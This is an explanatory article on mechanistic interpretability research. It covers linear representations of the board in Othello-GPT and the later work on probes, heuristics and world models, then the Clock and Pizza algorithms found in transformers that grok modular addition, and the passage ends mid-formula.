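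| Average errors per board | No edit | Nonlinear method | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Errors on this measure come in pairs, since each illegal move in the network's top $N$ takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.10 means that at least 95% of the boards had no errors. The figure for the nonlinear method is at least 94%, so the two methods change colours almost equally well, and Nanda and colleagues call them equally effective. The linear method is easier to use because the experimenter only adds a known vector once per layer, instead of running repeated gradient descent through a second network.

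This was also a much better test than the edits in Nanda's post, which he considered the weakest part of his work. He had reversed a square's coordinate after a single layer and looked at a handful of examples. The first worked immediately, but for others he had to adjust the size of the edit or move it to a different layer. Changing two squares at once was less reliable.

### What the linear directions made it possible to find

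Because each part of the network adds its output to the residual stream, a linear reading of the stream is the sum of separate readings, one for each part:

$$p \cdot (f_1 + f_2 + \dots) = p \cdot f_1 + p \cdot f_2 + \dots$$

A researcher who has a linear direction for "D1 is mine" can work out how much each attention head or neuron contributed to it. The output of a nonlinear probe can't be split into separate contributions like this. Nanda and colleagues used these linear directions to investigate how the network computes the board state from the moves.

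**Empty squares.** Apart from the four centre squares, which start the game full, a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there. The network could track this if attention heads in the first layer copied each past move to the current position. To check, the reanalysis used the weights to calculate what each head would write after a given move, and compared this with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. If the head writes "played", the two should point in opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites, averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares.

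The timing fits too. The probe could tell empty squares from full ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% accuracy immediately after it, before the first MLP layer. This is a small but real piece of reverse engineering because it traces a feature from the input through particular weights to the direction where the probe finds it.

The reanalysis also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. Nanda had noticed heads like these on his first pass, before he had any idea what they meant.

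The network also has a linear direction for whether the latest move flipped a disc to the other colour. Few discs flip on any one move, so plain accuracy would be misleading. Lee used the F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, and the probes scored 97 out of 100. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one flipped disc reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486, measured against the board on which that disc had not flipped. The network evidently uses this information, though this edit is much less reliable than editing ownership directly.

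It is slightly odd that the network computes this, because an eight-layer transformer can't apply the flips from 60 moves one after another, as a programmer naturally would. Nanda and colleagues offer the direction as a clue to how the network tracks the board, but they don't give a full account of the circuit.

If the network computes its moves from its representation of the board, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared before the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

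The pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal, so the strictness of requiring a complete board doesn't seem to explain it. They suggest that the network has shortcuts for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves.

Editing the network's representation of the board still worked on 1,000 late positions, averaging 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. So the network seems to use both the board and something else. Nanda and colleagues had expected the network to compute the board first, and reported that their account "does not explain the entire model".

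### The prediction made in advance

After finishing the work, Nanda learned that Olah and Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, had already disagreed about whether the model's representation was linear. By Nanda's account, Olah had "pre-registered" a prediction that the nonlinear probe was computing something on top of an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation itself was nonlinear.

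The forecast matters because it came before the result, as the test of prediction requires, and because a well-informed person expected the opposite. The disagreement is also evidence that the question was open, even though "mine" and "theirs" now seem obvious. However, the story comes from Nanda's post, where he reports it second-hand ("I gather that") and doesn't give the wording of the prediction or say how confident Olah was.

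Olah's prediction, as Nanda reports it, was also fairly loose. Olah predicted that there would be some underlying linear representation, but didn't specify what it would represent. If the labels "mine" and "theirs" had failed, a supporter of the hypothesis could have kept proposing other pairs.

Wattenberg contributed an analogy to the follow-up paper that makes this worry more precise. In it, a network that models gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it is also a linear representation of distance squared, the quantity in Newton's law. Almost any representation can therefore count as linear, given enough freedom to choose the variable.

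There was little freedom in choosing the labels here. A single rule, reversing the labels whenever the turn changes, covers all 64 squares and has no adjustable parameters. The symmetry of the game gives an independent reason for the rule, and adding the resulting vectors changes the network's moves in the way the labels imply. All of this would be unlikely if the network's own representation were nonlinear, so I think the result is strong evidence that this particular network's representation is linear. It is weaker evidence about networks in general, and Nanda calls it "moderate".

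### What was new

Li and colleagues had already found that the network represents the board and uses that representation, even for impossible boards. They had also used it to build a tool that shows which squares matter for each predicted move. Nanda wrote that his results only slightly strengthened the case that predicting the next token can produce a model of the world.

Nanda changed the variable from a piece's colour to whether it is "mine", meaning black on black's turn and white on white's turn. This produced a new claim about the network, that for every square one direction separates those cases from their opposites. The change might still look like relabelling under the substitution test, because the definition can replace the word "mine". Li and colleagues hadn't made the new claim, and it is hard to reconcile with a representation that is nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda and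 colleagues say their results don't contradict the earlier paper. That is true of its measurements, since linear probes for black and white still fail, but less true of its interpretation.

The new variable also explains why linear probes failed and nonlinear ones succeeded, why Nanda's two probes pointed in opposite directions, and why some neurons seemed to change their meaning every other move. These had looked like separate facts, but after the relabelling they all follow from one assumption about what the network stores.

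The linear reanalysis made interventions simpler, with about the same success rate, and gave access to parts of the computation that the nonlinear probe could not reach. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) both use this access, starting from labels relative to the current player. Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about networks that play Go.

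The biggest gap is how the network works out who owns each disc. Finding the empty squares takes one layer of attention, but ownership depends on every capture so far, and the network has to calculate it for all positions in the game at once. Nanda listed this among the open problems in his post and called it "where the actual meat of the problem is". The linear directions show researchers the result of that calculation, and the "flipped" direction is probably an intermediate step.

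## Has the linear account of Othello-GPT held up?

The linear account has held up well as a description of how the network stores the board. Larger claims based on Othello-GPT have had more mixed results. Whether researchers can read the board from the network, whether the network uses it, and whether the network has a "world model" are separate questions. A network might use the board to choose its moves without having a world model, depending on what that term means. Nanda's reanalysis was about the first two questions, while much of the later criticism is about world models.

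### Reading the board

A probe can score well simply because its target is easy to guess from the input. Anyone with the list of moves in an Othello game can easily tell which squares are full and who placed each disc, but working out which discs have since changed colour is hard.

In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far a probe could get without that hard part. Garg trained simple classifiers on features of the move list that include who placed each disc but never simulate a flip. Their accuracy is the "floor". The ceiling is 1, because the moves fully determine the board. Garg then calculated how much of the gap each probe closes:

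$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

(The scores are rounded, so recalculating the last figure from them gives a slightly higher number.)

The linear probe for colour beat simple guessing in the 2023 results, but it does worse than a classifier that ignores flips altogether.

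Switching to the labels "mine" and "theirs" raises the floor by one point and the linear probe's score by 25, so nearly all of the improvement comes from how the network stores the board rather than from the labels being easier.

Garg's nonlinear probe for colour closed only 45% of the gap. The accuracy that Li and colleagues reported in 2022 implies that their probe closed about 92%, so Garg's lower figure probably has more to do with the choice of classifiers than with the network.

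Some other well-known probing results did much worse in the same audit. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education or social class from a chatbot's activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier given only the conversation text scored 0.92 to 0.98. Garg did not test whether any of the models use the information the probes read. A better set of simple features could also still raise the floor against which the Othello probes are compared.

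### Squares, colours and tensor products

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. The 2023 results did not show how these directions are related. For example, the directions for "C3 is mine" and "C4 is mine" might have nothing in common. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Andrew Lee, who ran the 2023 experiments, and his coauthors Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg looked for structure that the directions share.

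They used an idea that Paul Smolensky published in 1990 for storing structured information in vectors. Each square $s$ gets a vector $r_s$, and each possible state $c$ (mine, theirs or empty) gets a vector $f_c$. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a small table, $r_s f_c^\top$, which is their tensor product. The whole board is the sum of 64 such tables:

$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^\top,$$

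where $y(s)$ is the actual state of square $s$. To check whether square $s$ is in state $c$, one calculates $r_s^\top B f_c$ and sees whether it is higher than the score for the other states.

Suppose there are only two squares, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two states, "mine" = (1, 0) and "theirs" = (0, 1). If the first square is mine and the second is theirs, then

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

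"The first square is mine" scores 1 and "the first square is theirs" scores 0. These scores are exact because the vectors for different squares are perpendicular. If there are more squares than dimensions, the vectors have to overlap and the scores interfere a little, but the right state can still score highest.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe to learn the square vectors, the state vectors and a linear map $M$ from the network's activations to $B$. The probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers in each square vector and two in each state vector. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes.

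The separation into squares and states captures something that ordinary compression misses. When the researchers compressed the ordinary probes to the same size using truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that makes no assumptions about squares or states, accuracy fell to 85%. Redundancy among the 192 directions therefore doesn't fully explain the smaller size.

The square vectors also partly reproduce the layout of the board, although neither the moves nor the probe's labels specify which squares are next to each other. About 60% of a square vector's nearest neighbours belong to adjacent squares. The row and column distances between two squares explain 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. When the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, the share explained fell to 24%. So some of the geometry comes from which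 boards occur in play, and the rest seems to come from the network.

Since $M$ is linear, the score for a square and a state is still a weighted sum of the activations $h$:

$$r_s^\top M(h) f_c = w_{s,c} \cdot h.$$

Each pair of a square vector and a state vector therefore produces a linear direction $w_{s,c}$ that closely matches the one an ordinary probe learns separately. This is why Lee and colleagues suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure. A researcher who trains 192 separate probes can easily miss that the 192 resulting directions come from a much smaller set of parts.

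This amends the linear account without overturning it. The board state can still be read linearly, but the directions are now known to be related to one another. The evidence is limited because the researcher has to choose the structure before training the probe, and because with 64 dimensions per square the new probe is just another way of writing the old ones. Lee and colleagues explicitly don't claim that Othello-GPT itself computes tensor products.

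### Using the board

Nanda's first edits became less reliable when he changed two squares at once. Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once by adding the vectors for each change, and the average number of errors stayed close to zero with both the ordinary linear directions and the tensor product ones. However, they searched for the best edit strengths separately on each test board, which makes success easier than using one fixed strength.

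*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) ran a harder test by checking whether the directions still work when the rules change. It trained networks on pairs of Othello-like games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, and in another, it removes the trapped discs. Directions from a probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other, nearly as well as directions from that game's own probe. The network evidently reuses one representation of the board for both games.

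They also kept the rules of Othello but scrambled which token stands for which square. The directions for the ordinary and scrambled versions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03. After a single rotation in each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

Some lists of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and the variant with fewer flips, but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles them. An MLP in layer 4 marks the squares on which the games disagree, and a single attention head in layer 5 passes this on to later computation. The researchers then pushed this circuit towards one game or the other, before any move had settled which game was being played. Among moves legal in only one of the games, ordinary Othello's share of the probability rose from 48% to 68% when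 they pushed towards it, and fell to 1% when they pushed towards the variant.

These networks represent the board in a form shared across games and use a separate circuit to determine which rules apply. Even a complete account of the board directions would therefore leave out part of how they choose moves. Nanda had no reason to look for such a circuit, because his network was trained on only one game.

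### A bag of heuristics?

The 2023 reanalysis did not explain how the network computes who owns each disc. In 2024, researchers in a training programme under Nanda posted an interim report on LessWrong. Their best guess was that the network uses a "bag of independent heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

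They found one such rule in the first two layers. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This makes some sense, because the player who just moved is now the opponent and owns any discs the move captured. But the rule also fires in some positions where it is wrong, and later layers then have to correct the error. In many games, the network's reading of a square went up and down several times from layer to layer, as it would if the network were adding up many unreliable clues.

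The report also looked at how the network gets from the board to legal moves. There are 1,036 possible lines of discs that can make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect some group of them almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each promote a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns at this standard. With a cutoff of 0.9 and no restriction to single moves, the coverage was 90.6%. (The 1,036 lines include 76 that start from one of the four centre squares, where nobody can ever play, so the coverage of useful patterns may be somewhat higher.)

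Switching off these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average. The effect was specific, since the probabilities for other squares changed by 0.03%. It was small either because several neurons do the same job or because the network also has other ways to find the move.

A commenter objected that a parallel algorithm can look just like a heap of rules. The example was a circuit that adds two binary numbers in a fixed number of steps. It can't work through the digits from right to left, carrying as it goes, so it calculates every carry directly:

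$$\text{carry}_i = \bigvee_{j<i} \Big[ a_j \land b_j \land \bigwedge_{j<k<i} (a_k \lor b_k) \Big].$$

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Place $i$ receives a carry if some lower place $j$ has two ones and every place in between has at least one. Someone looking at the individual parts of this circuit would see many local checks and no sign of the method taught at school. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description generates all the rules. If it does, the network may still be running a neat algorithm.

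The rule for legal moves in Othello has the same form. For an empty square $s$, a direction $d$ and a number $n$ of trapped discs,

$$\text{legal}(s) = \bigvee_{d,\,n} \big[ \text{theirs}(s+d) \land \dots \land \text{theirs}(s+nd) \land \text{mine}(s+(n+1)d) \big].$$

This one line generates all the patterns, so the neurons that detect them could well be a parallel version of the real rule. The objection is weaker for disc ownership, where the A4 rule is sometimes wrong and can fairly be called a heuristic.

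Another commenter explained that ownership is harder because the network calculates the boards for all moves in the same sequence of layers, so the previous board is finished too late to use for the current one. The network has to work from partial information, which may be why it relies on rules that are usually right and then corrects their errors.

### Finding the rules automatically

The LessWrong report described a plan to automate the search for rule-like neurons, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* does this with decision trees. Aditya Singh and colleagues trained a small tree for each MLP neuron to predict its activation from the state of each square (mine, theirs or empty), the latest move and the discs it flipped. They then turned the branches where the neuron is highly active into readable rules. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance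 in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

Trees that used linear probe readings did about as well as trees that used the true board. This fits the linear account, in which the neurons get their information about the board from the directions the probes read.

The researchers also chose a pattern and switched off the neurons that detect it. They then compared positions where that pattern makes a move legal with positions where a different pattern makes the same move legal. For squares outside the central 4-by-4 block, the move lost at least nine tenths of its probability in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. So these neurons do roughly what their rules suggest. But in about two thirds of the first group the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they haven't found. They also point to circuits, found by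 another researcher, that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't follow explicit rules like these.

The heuristics research qualifies the 2023 reanalysis. Nanda and colleagues had already found that, late in the game, legal moves sometimes appear in the network before the complete board does. The board directions now look more like an estimate that the network revises from layer to layer than the output of one exact calculation. But the claim that these directions are linear doesn't depend on how the network arrives at them.

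### What a "world model" is

Three of the original Othello-GPT authors later tried to pin down the term. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require a simple way to get from a network's activations to a simplified description of the world. In symbols,

$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))).$$

For Othello, $w$ is a game in progress, $\alpha$ turns it into a list of moves, and $f_1$ is the part of the network up to some layer. The function $g$ is a probe that reads the board from the activations, and $\varphi$ gives the true board. The equation only has to hold approximately, but $g$ must belong to a class of simple functions chosen in advance, because otherwise almost any network would satisfy the equation.

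If only linear functions count as simple, the 2022 results for black and white would not have qualified, but the results for "mine" and "theirs" do. The reanalysis therefore showed that Othello-GPT meets a stricter standard than the original paper had established.

Li and colleagues add three more conditions, and Othello-GPT does fairly well on all of them. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function can read it straight from the input. Garg's floor comes close to testing this, and simple functions of the moves got only about 81% of squares right. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function can read it from the output. Different boards can have the same legal moves, so even a perfect list of legal moves would not reveal the whole board. It is "causal" if changing it predictably changes some aspect of the output, and the editing experiments show that it does.

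A much stronger version, which they call "causally complete", requires the world model to determine the network's entire output. Othello-GPT probably doesn't meet this standard, because Li and colleagues say it combines a world model with "a variety of brittle heuristics".

Their definition covers only the current state of the world. It does not require the network to simulate what a move would do, and perfect predictions alone don't satisfy it. For instance, a program could play noughts and crosses flawlessly from a lookup table without containing what people would normally call a model of the game. Chawla and colleagues use "world model" in much the same sense, for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state.

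### Tests of behaviour

Other researchers judge world models by what a network does. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that predicting legal moves can be a very weak test. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it keeps no record of the board.

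Their own tests check moves further ahead. If two openings lead to the same Othello board, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards and a continuation is legal after only one of the openings, the network should allow it only after that one. The researchers also replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones and checked whether it could still finish the game legally. They ran these tests on Li and colleagues' two original networks.

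| Test (1 is perfect) | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same continuations | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Different boards, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Different boards, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games with 10% of moves replaced | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The network trained on random games, which Nanda reanalysed, easily passes the paper's tests, and only the championship network fails. The first result is some of the best behavioural evidence in favour of the network that the linear account describes. A reader could easily miss this and take the paper's general message, that generative models have less coherent world models than they appear to, as a verdict on Othello-GPT as a whole.

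It is less clear why the championship network fails. Strong players reach only some of the possible positions, but the network was also trained on far less data, about 140,000 games compared with 20 million.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, to check whether the results extend to other networks. When the models were trained on all of the random games, fewer than 0.1% of their top predictions were illegal moves, but with only 2,000 games, 34% to 77% were. When the models trained on the full data had to produce two moves at a time, their error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello.

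Yuan and Søgaard also found that the models' internal representations align closely, and call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided. This seems too generous, because they compared the last hidden layer of each model, just before its output. Models that have learned to predict the same legal moves should have similar representations there even if they track the board in different ways, or don't track all of it.

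### The rules of the game

In *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026), Cao, Hindupur and Ba asked whether Othello-GPT's activations reflect the rules that determine how one board state leads to another, as well as the board state itself. They separated three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. Linear probes on layer 5 could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds of illegal move from each other.

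The total probability the network gives to illegal moves is low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% near the end. This measure is stricter than the 0.01% error rate from 2022, which counted only the network's top prediction. The increase comes in the same part of the game where Nanda and colleagues found signs of shortcuts, but neither study tested whether the two are connected.

Cao and colleagues then tried to detect illegal moves without any labelled examples. They measured how far the activations shift from one move to the next, and compared the shifts just before and just after each move. A random illegal move scored higher on this comparison than a random legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure rose to about 75% when they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into a small number of active features. This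 is a modest result, and they didn't test whether the network uses any of these signals. It adds some support to the broader claim about world models but doesn't change the case for the linear account of the board.

### New tasks

The strongest evidence against a general world model comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They reasoned that a network that has really learned Othello should use the board when it learns a new task from a few examples. So they created many small tasks in which every board has a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on each task. They then checked whether a network gives the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and tends to give different answers for different boards.

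| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained first on Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict Othello moves did not help the transformer treat equivalent games alike, and it made the transformer more likely to confuse different boards. For all five types of network in the study, two different boards were more likely to get the same answer if they had the same legal moves. A network trained to output the board itself often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The researchers suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal.

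This is a problem for anyone who took Othello-GPT as proof that next-token prediction gives a network a general understanding of the game, but much less of one for the linear account. Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks and report that the top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT. Also, a probe that gets 99.6% of squares right would make a mistake on nearly one board in four if its errors were independent, so some mistakes on whole boards are compatible with excellent probes.

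More importantly, the residual stream carries information about the individual moves and which moves are legal next, as well as the board, and further training can use any of it. Nanda and colleagues showed that Othello-GPT uses the board directions to predict moves, but they did not claim that it would use them to learn a different task.

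## What algorithm did forum researchers find inside a grokking network?

In August 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted an almost complete account of how one small transformer does modular addition after grokking. The network places numbers on circles and adds them by adding angles. Modular addition is a much smaller problem than tracking an Othello board. Researchers can read the board from Othello-GPT, but they still can't fully explain how the network calculates it.

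### The original experiments

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to fill in the missing entries of small tables. One was the addition table for the numbers 0 to 96, with sums that wrap round at 97. Others used subtraction, division, polynomials, or permutations (reorderings) of five objects. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3.

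The best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. Power and colleagues left weight decay out of this run to emphasise how late generalisation can start. They kept it in most of their experiments, because networks trained with it needed less than half as much data as they did with most of the other changes tried.

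The delay also depends heavily on the amount of data. On one of the permutation tasks, when the training set was around 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data made the median network take 40% to 50% longer to generalise. Networks trained on one polynomial, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

Power and colleagues also plotted the networks' output weights and found that the numbers in modular addition tended to form circles or cylinders. They did not work out what calculation produced these shapes.

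### Addition as rotation

Lieberum simplified the experiment to a transformer with one layer, and noticed that its activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. Nanda then worked out what the waves were for. He found the algorithm by studying the weights, and hadn't thought of it beforehand. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Nanda and Lieberum wrote with Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt for the machine learning conference ICLR 2023, gives the fullest account.

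Their main network adds modulo 113. It takes "a b =" as input and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with strong weight decay. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all of the other pairs right too.

The algorithm starts by choosing a whole number $k$, called the frequency, and setting

$$w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

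Each number $a$ then has the angle $wa$ on a circle. As $a$ increases from 0 to 113, the angle goes round the circle exactly $k$ times and ends where it began, so angles wrap round in the same way as sums modulo 113.

The network first looks up $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$. This is easy for a transformer because its embedding is a table with a separate entry for every number, so it can store any function of $a$.

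The second step combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The third step gives each possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

Each output has its own fixed $c$, so $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants that the network can store as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

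The hard part is the multiplication in the second step. Fixed weights can only add up multiples of the inputs, and here the network has to multiply one input's cosine by the other's. Attention can do this, because it multiplies one quantity calculated from the input by another. The MLP layer helps in a less obvious way, which surprised Nanda. His post gives the approximation

$$\text{ReLU}(0.5 + \cos(wa) + \cos(wb)) \approx 0.71 + 0.70\,(\cos(wa) + \cos(wb)) + 0.43\cos(wa)\cos(wb).$$

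The last term is one of the products that the network needs. The other terms cancel out when later weights combine many neurons.

### An example with seven numbers

Suppose the network adds modulo 7 with $k = 1$, and the inputs are $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1.

The angle for 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434. The angle for 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The identities give

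$$\cos(w(a+b)) = (-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) = 0.623,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = (0.434)(-0.223) + (-0.901)(-0.975) = 0.782.$$

These are the cosine and sine of the angle for 1, although no step ever computed "8" or subtracted 7. The scores are:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.623 | 1.000 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 | −0.223 |

The right answer wins by 0.377. Its closest rivals are 0 and 2, its neighbours on the circle.

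### Why one circle isn't enough

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours are much closer. If $k = 1$, the best wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.9985$, so the right answer's score is only about 0.0015 higher.

Changing the frequency doesn't help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts all 113 numbers at evenly spaced points on the circle, in a different order. For $k = 14$, the nearest wrong answers differ from the right answer by 8, since $14 \times 8 = 112$, one less than 113. They also score 0.9985. The network could multiply all its scores by several thousand to widen the gap, but this would require large weights, which weight decay penalises.

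Adding up the scores from several frequencies distinguishes the right answer much better, because each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, for a total of about 0.008, while the right answer totals 2. An answer that is off by 16 still scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.962), but it scores about −0.65 at a third frequency, 52.

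Nanda's main network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. The frequencies seem arbitrary, since a network trained from a different random starting point used just 40, 44 and 53.

### Evidence that the network works this way

The researchers used Fourier transforms, which rewrite a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list of 113 numbers has 56 possible frequencies, but the network's embedding makes significant use of only six, and later layers use five of those. This pattern is very unlikely to occur by chance, but it doesn't show what the network does with the waves.

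The weights that turn MLP activations into scores are more informative. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, account for almost all of these weights. The researchers measured the MLP activations along these directions and found $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, as the algorithm requires. These functions explain 93% to 98% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity.

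The algorithm also predicts the network's final scores, one for each combination of input pair and possible answer. A sum of five $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ terms, each with one fitted coefficient, explains 95% of the variance in these roughly 1.4 million scores.

To check that the network depends on these components, the researchers removed them. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while deleting any other frequency did not. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP activations halved the test loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Removing only those ten directions raised the test loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (a loss of 4.73).

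The network works well with only the parts that the account describes and fails completely without them. This matters more than the halved loss, which was already so small that the change makes no practical difference. The account turns the circles that Power and colleagues had plotted into a procedure that specifies nearly every output and identifies which parts to remove in an experiment, so it does far more than rename the circles.

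### Following the algorithm through training

Once the researchers knew which frequencies the finished network used, they defined two measures to look for those frequencies in copies saved earlier in training.

**Restricted loss** is the loss calculated from only the parts of the scores that correspond to $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. If it is low, the addition algorithm already works, even if something else in the network is masking its effect.

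To calculate **excluded loss**, the researchers removed only the key frequencies and measured the network's loss on the training data. If the network has memorised its training examples, the loss should barely rise, because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies. If it uses the addition algorithm to get those examples right, the loss should rise much more.

The two measures divide training into three phases:

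| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls with training loss | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

During circuit formation, the training and test losses barely change for 8,000 epochs, but the network gradually relies less on memorised answers and more on the addition algorithm, even for examples it has already memorised. The total size of its weights also falls. Test performance improves suddenly only in the cleanup phase, when the network loses what is left of the memorised solution. Four other runs with different random starting points went through the same phases.

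This counts against a rival explanation by Beren Millidge, in which training wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. If training were a random walk, there would be no reason to expect thousands of epochs of steady progress towards one particular algorithm. The phases alone don't explain why the network memorises first or why it then moves to a solution that generalises.

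The researchers could only apply the measures in retrospect, because they needed the finished network to find out which frequencies to track. They also tried a version that doesn't require knowing the frequencies, which calculates the excluded loss for all 56 and takes the highest, and it gave similar results. But this version still requires knowing that the network will use waves, and the researchers say they can't predict when a network will grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes progress measures in general as retrospective, and grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated them most completely.

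### The clock and the pizza

The account fits Nanda's network very well, but other networks can solve the same problem differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock because it adds angles, as people do on a clock face to work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. They then changed the network slightly, fixing its attention so that every position always got the same weight. This network also placed numbers on circles, but it used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

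The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the positions of $a$ and $b$ on the circle:

$$\text{midpoint} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right) \times \left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line a midpoint is closest to, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. It doesn't need to multiply anything, because absolute values are enough. For any angle $t$,

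$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t,$$

so subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates gives roughly $\cos(w(a+b))$, multiplied by a factor that depends on $a-b$. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values.

That extra factor is how an experimenter can tell the two algorithms apart:

$$\text{Clock score} = \cos(w(a+b-c)),$$
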